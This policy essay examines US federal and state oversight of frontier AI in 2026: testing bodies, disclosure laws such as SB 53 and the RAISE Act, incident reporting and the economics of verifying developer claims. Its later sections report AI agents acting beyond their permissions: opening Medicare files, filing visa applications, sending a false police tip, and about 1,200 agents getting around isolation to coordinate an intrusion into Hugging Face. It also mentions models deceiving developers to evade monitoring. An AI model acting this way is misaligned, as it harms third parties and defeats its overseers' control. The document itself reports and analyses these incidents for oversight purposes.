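The agencies had until 1 August to settle the details. By early July they were negotiating with the companies over benchmarks, timelines and who would get new models inside the United States and abroad. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that an announcement was possible within a week. None had come by the end of the month, when *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed points that were still unclear, including the review process, the definition of a frontier model, and whether the framework was truly voluntary.

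On 3 August the White House said that it had finished the framework but wouldn't publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House had still not released the document in September. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but everyone else had to rely on leaks.

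There are decent reasons to keep the benchmarks secret, since a company that knew the questions could train its model to answer them, and a hostile government could learn which weaknesses worry American officials. The case for keeping the procedure secret seems much weaker. Without seeing the procedure, outsiders can't tell how long a test should last, what officials do with a bad result, or what happens when a company declines to take part. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that decisions of such public consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

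Relying on consent has drawbacks for both governments and developers. A developer can refuse testing, and the developers with the most to hide have the most reason to. But refusing may be unwise. Mondaq's legal analysis *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* suggests that taking part could be close to mandatory in practice, since a company that stayed out would risk its reputation and invite scrutiny on national security grounds.

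The administration had already pressured AI companies. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the White House also told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, feared that officials might use the order's provision on trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. That provision gives officials a say in who gets a powerful model first.

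The order promises confidentiality, but under its terms it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A company would need a separate agreement, or another law, to hold officials to the promise. Critics who want compulsory testing and companies that fear favouritism therefore have some common ground. A statute that applied the same test to every developer and specified what officials could do with the results would make it harder for developers to refuse testing and for officials to act on grudges. Governments would still need to decide whether officials should be able to stop a release.

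### The American and British testers' resources

The American centre's budget is $10 million a year, which may be less than a developer spends on a small part of one training run. The British budget is roughly $80 million, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

The difference matters more as models become harder to test. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods would check only whether it booked the right flight. To find a serious mistake made along the way, a tester has to review every step the agent took. For long tasks, this takes many hours of skilled work or a lot of computing, and the tester may have at most 30 days. Kapoor argues that no standard process yet exists for testing how safely agents behave in the real world, so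 CAISI can't buy one.

UK AISI has more money for researchers and computers, with a budget of $80 million, but it can't compel an American company to share its next model, so it needs the companies' consent just as much. Kolt and colleagues note that several developers had promised British officials early or priority access to their models for safety research. The British government had also asked leading companies about their safety practices and published the details. The size of a budget doesn't show how good the tests are, though it would be surprising if a body with an eighth of the money could examine as many models as thoroughly.

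OpenAI has asked policymakers to give more money and support to the American centre that tests its models. A credible government test benefits a company that expects to pass it, and it would benefit OpenAI more than a small rival that lacked the staff to deal with the testers.

### How CAISI lost its directors and stopped publishing

Besides its money problems, the centre lost its director in April 2026. Collin Burns started on a Monday, and by Thursday the White House had removed him because of his past at Anthropic. According to a Washington Post account summarised by Slashdot (2026), Anthropic was fighting with the administration at the time, and some senior figures at the White House had not known in advance that Burns was the choice.

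His successor, Chris Fall, was a scientist who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term. He resigned on 20 July, three months after taking over (Axios, 2026). A Commerce Department spokesperson told CyberScoop that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would become acting director, but didn't explain why Fall was leaving. Raman was still doing both jobs in November, so the government's main testing body had no full-time head during the last days of work on the framework, or when OpenAI released its first model at the Critical cyber level.

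CAISI stopped publishing its evaluations before Fall left. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports while the administration carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, and his office later led the discussions of the framework with companies. CAISI could still test models and share its findings inside the government. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

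Senator Ted Budd objected on 26 June. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026) to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, he asked them to let the centre publish as much as possible. He argued that outside researchers build on its findings, and that its reports on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. DeepSeek's models illustrate how much was lost in the pause, because the usual reasons for confidentiality hardly applied to them. Anyone can download them, so CAISI needed no company's permission to test them and had no American company's secrets to protect.

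Budd wanted CAISI and the NSA to work together, and he accepted that some research might have to stay secret. This seems about right for most evaluations. CAISI could publish how it tested a model and what level of danger it found, but withhold the details that would help an attacker.

The original explanation for the pause has also become less convincing. If the centre had to stay quiet while the agencies carried out the order, it could have resumed once they finished the framework in August, but the Associated Press reported in November that it still hadn't. The pause may not cover everything, because Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, published a chemistry benchmark in October through a partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) explains that the benchmark, DualChem, should help agencies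 judge the risks of using models in chemistry. DualChem is useful, particularly since the executive order's own benchmarks leave chemistry out, but publishing it only lets others run the test and doesn't reveal what the government found when it tested an unreleased model.

### Whether the centre should be closer to the president

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, adds that six months earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. If so, the White House had helped run it since about April, well before anyone reported a change in its status. Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press about the request to report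 informally to a White House office. The AP report doesn't name the office, so this may or may not be the same arrangement.

To justify the move, a White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the administration decides AI policy. Others who spoke to the Associated Press thought that the president's attention could bring the centre prominence and perhaps funding. That hope is reasonable, because a body with $10 million, no permanent director and no power to stop a release needs powerful allies if anyone is to act on its warnings. The officials who ran the framework already worked at the White House, and testers who can talk to them in person may achieve more than testers who send reports from another department.

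Critics worry that White House staff might alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. None cited a case of this, but the halt in publication makes such a case hard to detect, because outsiders can't compare the centre's original conclusions with what the White House announces. Toh also fears that treating model safety purely as a national security issue will push aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The executive order's narrow focus on cyberattacks lends some support to this concern.

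Independence matters less for some of the centre's work than for the rest. If a tester's job is to warn the president, being close to him helps, provided that staff can bring bad news without losing their jobs. Burns lost his post after four days, which is not encouraging on that point, although the reasons were his previous employer and the way he was chosen, not anything he found. If the job is also to inform Congress, the states and the public, the right to publish matters more than closeness to the president, because legislators can't base a bill on a warning they never see.

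Congress could give the centre influence and independence by setting in law its budget, its director's term and its right to publish. Otherwise each administration can rename it, replace its leaders and decide what it may release, as this one did within eighteen months. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what role government testing has left if the largest companies are also setting up internal evaluators and hiring private ones. One answer is that the centre can draw on classified knowledge, which private evaluators seldom have. But for now it can use that knowledge only on models that companies choose to submit, and it can't tell the public what it finds.

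## Laws that make developers disclose and report

Disclosure laws leave developers less choice about what to tell officials and the public. California's SB 53 deserves close attention because New York later copied much of it.

### What SB 53 makes developers publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the demanding duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates. Developers with less revenue have to publish only basic facts about a model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

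Computing power is an unreliable guide to a model's ability, so the legislature planned for revisions. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, whether to update the definitions, but the department can't change them itself.

A large developer's main public document is its "frontier AI framework". In it, the company explains how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, decides whether its safeguards are good enough for release, protects model weights and uses outside evaluators. The company must review the framework at least once a year. Within 30 days of making a material change, it must publish the new version and justify the change.

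The company must also comply with its own framework, which may be the most important duty in the law. A developer that broke a published safety promise used to risk mainly its reputation, but now the state can sue. The company still writes the promise, though, and could narrow a threshold, as Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of doing, if it published its reasons.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information is enough, which limits the paperwork. But outsiders can't repeat the tests from a summary, and Wan and colleagues found that almost no company made this possible. Giving someone a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so a developer can let CAISI test a model without publishing a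 report first.

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A developer that honestly and reasonably judged a dangerous model to be safe would therefore not break this rule, but one that hid a bad test result probably would.

### What developers report in confidence

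Companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them, sometimes for months. A large developer must therefore send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer proposes.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines as any of these:

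- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

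A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision.

These definitions are very narrow. SB 53 would not require a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights until somebody got hurt. Only the clause on deception covers a near miss, and it depends on the developer detecting the deception. Kolt and colleagues wanted governments to hear about near misses generally, for the good reason that officials can still do something about them.

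A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report must give the date, a plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public may also send reports, but the office has to review only those from developers.

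The public won't see the reports, because the incident section, as reproduced on the legal research site Counsel Stack, exempts them from California's public records law. State officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after seriously considering risks such as the exposure of trade secrets. The office must produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information from 1 January 2027, so it had no duty to publish a summary during 2026. Anonymity will be hard to preserve because the country has perhaps five to ten frontier developers. Readers may guess whose incident it was if the office gives any detail, but they won't learn much without it.

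The law also protects whistleblowers, because an official can't tell an unreported incident from one that never happened. A developer may not punish covered employees for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

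Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that fails to publish or report, makes a forbidden statement or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. Even for the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is only 0.2% of a year's revenue. Several violations could add up, and a lawsuit would be embarrassing, but a company might still decide that the fine would cost less than a delay. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

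### How New York, Illinois and the EU differ

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, approved the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments brought it much closer to SB 53. Morrison Foerster writes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way.

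The main difference is that New York gives developers 72 hours to disclose an incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York's report form, reproduced by the insurance publisher IRMI, requires the same few facts as California's, and most companies could supply these within three days. A company may know little else by then except that something has gone wrong, whereas after 15 days it can probably explain what happened. But California lets developers amend their reports later, so its legislators could shorten the deadline without forcing anyone to guess at causes.

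New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the law, with the power to make rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that large developers will pay assessments towards the cost of oversight. A permanent office with its own income could build expertise that a disaster agency lacks. But the negotiators removed the bill's requirements for outside audits and whistleblower protection, and lowered the maximum fines. The earlier text allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. The governor's office announced limits of $1 million and $3 million.

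Illinois's SB 315 has the same general structure. Its distinctive feature is a mandatory audit by an outside body.

The EU's rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institution. The EU sets a lower computing threshold and can designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. Its Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act, has different deadlines for reporting incidents, depending on their severity.

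| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed 29 September 2025 | Final version signed 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Approved by mid-2026 | Act dates from June 2024 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required | Required, under the Code |
| Harms covered | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as California | High casualty or financial threshold, like the other state laws | Also disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm |
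| Outside evaluators | Developer discloses how far it used them | Same as California | Mandatory | Not mandatory under the Act itself |
| Distinctive reporting rule | 15 days for incidents, 24 hours if danger to life is imminent; regular confidential summaries on internal use | 72 hours for incidents | Audit by an outside body | Deadlines vary with severity |
| Source | California Legislature | Morrison Foerster, MultiState | CSIS | CSIS |

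In August 2026 the European Commission issued its first binding requests for information to developers. The power to make such requests addresses a weakness of the state laws, under which officials mostly receive documents whose contents the statute prescribes. If a developer's summary is too vague, the Commission can ask a further question and expect an answer.

CSIS observes that the strictest state proposals have failed, while more modest ones that mirror what the industry already does have become law. For example, none of the newer bills it examined from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York includes SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. If careful developers already publish frameworks and system cards, a law requiring these documents will change their behaviour only slightly, though it will make it harder for them to stop publishing when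 a rival publishes less. The law should have more effect on other developers. California's legislators gave this as a reason for SB 53, finding that some developers' voluntary reports were inconsistent and insufficient.

### Two incidents that the state laws probably didn't cover

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September.

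SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the incident to anyone. Opening the files was a serious intrusion, but it apparently injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage. Even if the incident had qualified, OpenAI would have reported it to California's disaster agency. The statute lets state officials forward reports to the federal government and various state bodies, but it doesn't mention foreign governments or the organisation whose files the model opened. Australia therefore depended largely on OpenAI's willingness to disclose the incident.

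OpenAI also took at least ten days, and possibly as many as forty, to report the intrusion after discovering it. If New York's deadline had applied, it would have passed before OpenAI reported. California's would have too, unless OpenAI discovered the intrusion in the last week of August. The delay from June to August is harder for any of these laws to prevent. The reporting period starts only when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time to report.

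*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's test models submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic discovered this and some other incidents in late September and contacted the department on 8 October. The department processed none of the applications, and an official said the model had not compromised the department's systems. Police in Philadelphia also said they had received a false tip about a homicide from an Anthropic model.

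Anthropic also told the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had set up on 4 October. Late on Friday 9 October it published a report that confirmed several incidents, including the one in Philadelphia, but gave no details about the other government agencies involved.

| | OpenAI and the Medicare portal | Anthropic and the visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | June 2026 | May and August 2026 |
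| Developer discovers it | August | Late September |
| Developer tells the government | 10 September | 8 October |
| Time from discovery to report | 10 to 40 days | About one to two and a half weeks |

Anthropic reported sooner after discovering the problem, though it too would have missed a 72-hour deadline. California's law probably didn't apply to its case either, since a false visa application is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. The RAISE Act had not yet taken effect, and Congress had passed no comparable law. Both developers therefore deserve credit for reporting incidents that the main American disclosure laws probably didn't require them to disclose, but a less forthcoming company could probably keep a similar incident quiet without breaking those laws.

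### The White House calls reporting "not optional"

The task force responded to Anthropic's disclosure on 9 October. Its leaders said that notifying the government and repairing the damage was "not optional" and a "critical national security obligation". Companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, cooperate with the police, help anyone they have harmed and prevent further incidents. Curi and colleagues write that the requirements apply to all AI companies. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the announcement as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers.

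It is hard to see what makes this a legal obligation, since the task force cited no statute. It referred to a memorandum of understanding with leading developers, apparently the accord that Trump and company executives signed in late September. That accord is voluntary, although Trump calls it "morally binding", and it doesn't commit companies that never signed it. Curi and colleagues also point out that the statement didn't explain how the government would enforce the demand or punish a company that didn't comply.

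The task force also didn't define an incident, so developers must decide whether a blocked attempt or a strange test result counts. "Immediately" could mean within an hour or within a week. California's reports are exempt from disclosure under state law, but the task force's statement includes no promise of confidentiality, so a cautious company lawyer might advise reporting less than the company would otherwise share.

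Developers may well comply anyway. The task force's leaders include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, and a Pentagon undersecretary whose department buys AI. Companies also know from the administration's treatment of Anthropic earlier in the year that officials can hurt them without a reporting law.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and chair of the task force, was less categorical a week after the announcement. MeriTalk (2026) reports that on 17 October he cited the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, which suggests that reporting wasn't yet mandatory. He also said that if an AI product hacks a government or private website, its developer is responsible, however independently the product was acting.

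The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The period ends around 12 February 2027. Emil Michael, the Pentagon undersecretary, is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The president's science advisers will write a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The meeting on 15 October didn't discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan relays from Bloomberg.

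Even without a law, willing developers will probably report more than they do now if the reporting system has a secure channel, a clear form and someone competent to read the reports. Congress might also learn from the system which definitions work. But Clayton's recommendations will need to include a legal duty to report if they are to reach unwilling developers.

### Proposals in Congress

Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford introduced a disclosure bill on 24 September. WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency* gives its name as the AI Systems Transparency Act. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that the FTC would enforce it. The bill would require companies to disclose what data their models collect, how they protect children and adults, and what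 they do to prevent models from being misused or operating dangerously. Companies would update these disclosures when they released a new model or substantially changed an existing one. In an earlier letter, the four senators had compared system cards to nutrition labels.

The comparison suits the bill, which seems mainly designed to help people choose and use AI products. A label is less useful to an official worried about a model that hasn't yet gone on sale. A House bill from March, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, has a similar purpose. According to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*, the FTC would set requirements for documenting training data, computing power and intended uses, among other things. Developers would also describe their precautions for sensitive questions, such as those on elections, health care or biological weapons. Unlike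 the Senate bill, the House bill would exempt fully open-source models.

In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allies including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen argued that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The Medicare and visa cases support the narrower point that officials learn about such incidents late. They don't prove deliberate concealment, since developers' own reports brought them to light.

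AI that does AI research could outpace the government's standards without officials knowing, so *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes requiring developers to file confidential quarterly reports on research automation. The reports would use metrics that an auditor could check and describe how far people still oversee the work. Developers would have to tell the government about any material change within four business days. The government would publish a combined report once a year and could order an examination if it had cause for concern.

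The duty would apply to developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Combining the two measures would keep small companies out, but a cheap and capable model like o1-mini could still fall outside the duty if its developer had never trained a larger one. The regulator would therefore have to review the computing threshold regularly.

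Such reports might make figures like Anthropic's index of the research that Claude "leads" more useful to governments. Under the proposal, every covered developer would send officials figures at fixed intervals, and officials could have someone check them. The hard part is finding a measure that means the same thing at each company. If one developer counts lines of code and another counts completed experiments, a regulator will struggle to compare them. The idea was still attracting attention in late October, when *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described the group's framework as one that would give Washington a closer look while Clayton's task force was at work.

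### Cost, trade secrets and too many reports

Companies' main complaint about cost is that they must follow several sets of rules. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reports that the industry wants a single federal guideline instead of different ones in states such as California, New York and Colorado. The request is fair in principle, because reconciling different legal definitions doesn't make models safer.

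For frontier developers, though, the differences are smaller than the complaint suggests. One framework and one transparency report can satisfy both California and New York, and a system card can serve as the report in California. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually meet California's deadline as well, except when lives are in imminent danger. California's Office of Emergency Services can also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A company that followed the federal standard would then satisfy California's incident rules, even if it reported only to the federal government. Davis Polk describes a similar provision in New York. Congress could therefore spare companies duplicate incident reports without overriding the state laws.

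Trade secrets are a more serious concern. A detailed account of how a model got round its controls might reveal the developer's training methods to a competitor, or weak defences to an attacker. SB 53 lets a company remove trade secrets from its public documents, along with details that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what it removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years.

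These protections are generous, perhaps too generous. The developer decides what to black out, and readers can't tell whether a hidden paragraph contains a valuable method or an embarrassing test result. The company has to keep the original, so an investigator who obtained it could compare the two versions. Without such an investigation, the public has to trust the company's description of what it blacked out.

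Officials can also receive too many reports. Developers run many tests, and models often behave oddly in them. If a company reported every oddity for fear of punishment, a small office could spend its time on harmless errors and overlook an important report. This risk would be especially high for California's office, which must review every critical safety incident report that a developer submits.

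SB 53 avoids this by requiring developers to report very little, so it misses both the Medicare and the visa cases. The White House has done the opposite and demanded reports of every incident, without defining "incident". A better rule would probably set different deadlines for different events, as the EU's Code does. Developers could have 72 hours to report that a model had entered someone else's computer system without permission, whether or not anyone was hurt, and could list minor failures in a quarterly summary. An agency would still need staff who could recognise patterns in those summaries, and it would still know only about the incidents that developers had noticed.

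## Checking what developers say

Nearly everything in a system card, risk report or incident report comes from a company that will gain or lose by how officials react. The evidence may still be true, but how much officials can learn from it depends on whether anyone can verify it. Economists analyzed both verifiable and unverifiable claims in the 1980s.

### Claims that nobody can verify

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied unverifiable claims, which economists call cheap talk, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Their theory fits an AI developer and a regulator well. Suppose that an AI system's risk is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that only the developer knows it. The regulator wants the strictness of its rules to equal the risk, so a risk of 0.7 calls for a strictness of 0.7. The developer wants the strictness to be lower by an amount b.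 Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual strictness and the strictness it wants.

If b = 0.1 and the regulator believed any number it heard, a company with a risk of 0.7 would report 0.6. The regulator would expect this and add 0.1 back, so the company would report a still lower number, and so on. Soon the regulator could learn nothing from an exact number.

A vaguer statement can still carry some information. Let the company say "low" when the risk is below a cut-off c, and "high" otherwise. A regulator who hears "low" sets the strictness at the average risk in that range, which is c/2. On hearing "high", the regulator sets (1 + c)/2. A company exactly at the cut-off must find the two equally good, so the strictness it wants, c − b, lies halfway between them:

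c − b = (2c + 1)/4, and therefore c = 1/2 + 2b

With b = 0.1 the cut-off is 0.7, and the regulator sets the strictness of its rules at 0.35 if the developer says "low" and 0.85 otherwise. A system with a risk of 0.69 gets rules about half as strict as its risk warrants. A system with a risk of 0.1 gets rules that are too strict, because the regulator can't tell its developer apart from the others that say "low". Once b reaches 0.25 the cut-off reaches 1, so the developer says "low" whatever the risk and the regulator learns nothing.

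The company also suffers from its lack of credibility. At b = 0.1 its average loss is 0.041, but the loss would be only 0.010 if the regulator always learned the truth. The company should therefore want an honest auditor before it sees its test results, but it may not want one afterwards. If the risk turns out to be 0.45, the company can report "low" and get exactly the strictness it wanted, 0.35, so an auditor could only make things worse for it. An audit that a company can cancel after seeing its test results is therefore worth much less than one it has accepted in advance.

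### Evidence that a company can hide but not fake

A test result is better evidence than an assurance if an outsider can repeat the test or inspect the logs. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed why a company may then reveal everything. Suppose companies can withhold results but not falsify them, always prefer laxer rules, and have risks spread evenly from 0 to 1. If every company kept quiet, the regulator would assume the average risk, 0.5. Any company with a result below 0.5 would do better to publish. Those still silent would then average 0.75, so companies below 0.75 would publish too, and the average would rise again. Eventually only a company with the worst possible result would have nothing to gain by publishing, so the regulator could infer its result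 from its silence.

In practice, developers often stay silent and nobody assumes the worst. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) offers a reason, which is that the regulator may not know whether the company has anything to disclose. Suppose there is a 3/4 chance that a company has run the test. Companies with results above 2/3 then stay silent, and so do those that never ran it. The two groups are the same size and the regulator can't tell them apart, so it sets a strictness of 2/3 for every silent company, even one whose result was 1.

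A legislature can remove this excuse by making the test compulsory and having someone confirm that it took place. A company's silence about the result then suggests again that the result was bad, even if the law doesn't order the company to publish it. An auditor could do much the same by certifying a complete list of the tests a company has run. Such a list helps less with a judgement, such as that safeguards are "sufficient", which no outsider can repeat. To check a judgement, the auditor has to see the evidence behind it.

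These theories are too simple. They assume that the company knows its own risk, but METR got three very different time horizons from one set of data on GPT-5.6 Sol. They also assume that the regulator can punish silence by tightening the rules. American officials mostly can't, which may be one reason so many companies disclosed so little to Wan and colleagues. A company may also have good reasons to stay silent, such as keeping thieves from learning how it guards its model weights.

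Crawford and Sobel may also be too pessimistic about some developers, because their theory assumes that lying carries no penalty in itself. SB 53 penalises some false statements, and a developer that expects to deal with the same officials for years has a reputation to protect. But a compulsory test won't produce good evidence if the developer can run it half-heartedly. Somebody has to check how well the developer ran the test, and they need access to do so.

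### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, then investigated from inside OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

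OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. Six resembled questions that METR had published the day before, and OpenAI requested the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, whether the planned repairs would help, or whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

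METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and a copy of their messages, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. But the investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn even from its own researchers. METR's own standard for a thorough investigation is higher and would include running every model involved and searching the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

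OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. It invited the investigators back twice to deal with gaps they had pointed out, for a total of six days. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The third visit was the first time they had a set that covered the great majority of the agents using the message board. If the work had stopped on schedule, they would have based their conclusions on about a fifth of the transcripts they eventually saw. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits, but it could have refused them.

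Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident. The investigators caught some errors and expected there were others. They also noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. More money alone wouldn't have solved this, because the alternative was for people to spend far longer reading.

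OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could describe the terms of its engagement, and it stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. METR's dependence on good relations with companies is less visible but may matter more. Wijk and colleagues admit this dependence in a footnote, and add that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. These considerations affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, although they stand by their substantive conclusions. An evaluator's interests can therefore differ slightly from its readers', a difference that Crawford and Sobel call b.

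The investigators therefore learned little about OpenAI's conduct, though they found its staff forthcoming. Several OpenAI researchers told them that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, but the investigators did not establish who in the company knew this at the time or what anyone did about it. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". That is an allegation in a lawsuit, but it concerns the broader pattern that METR had agreed not to examine.

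A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* at the online forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board. That federal agency can start investigating an air crash without the airline's permission, whereas METR needed OpenAI's permission at every stage.

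### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. The paper also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. For example, an outsider can't tell from a finished model whether the company monitors every internal use.

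The companies seemed to accept this argument in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Yet as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

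The companies feared that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals, and one proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. The fear has some basis. METR has disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys this year, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information. But the same facts can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger, so companies with a broad right to protect secrets can easily use it to suppress findings.

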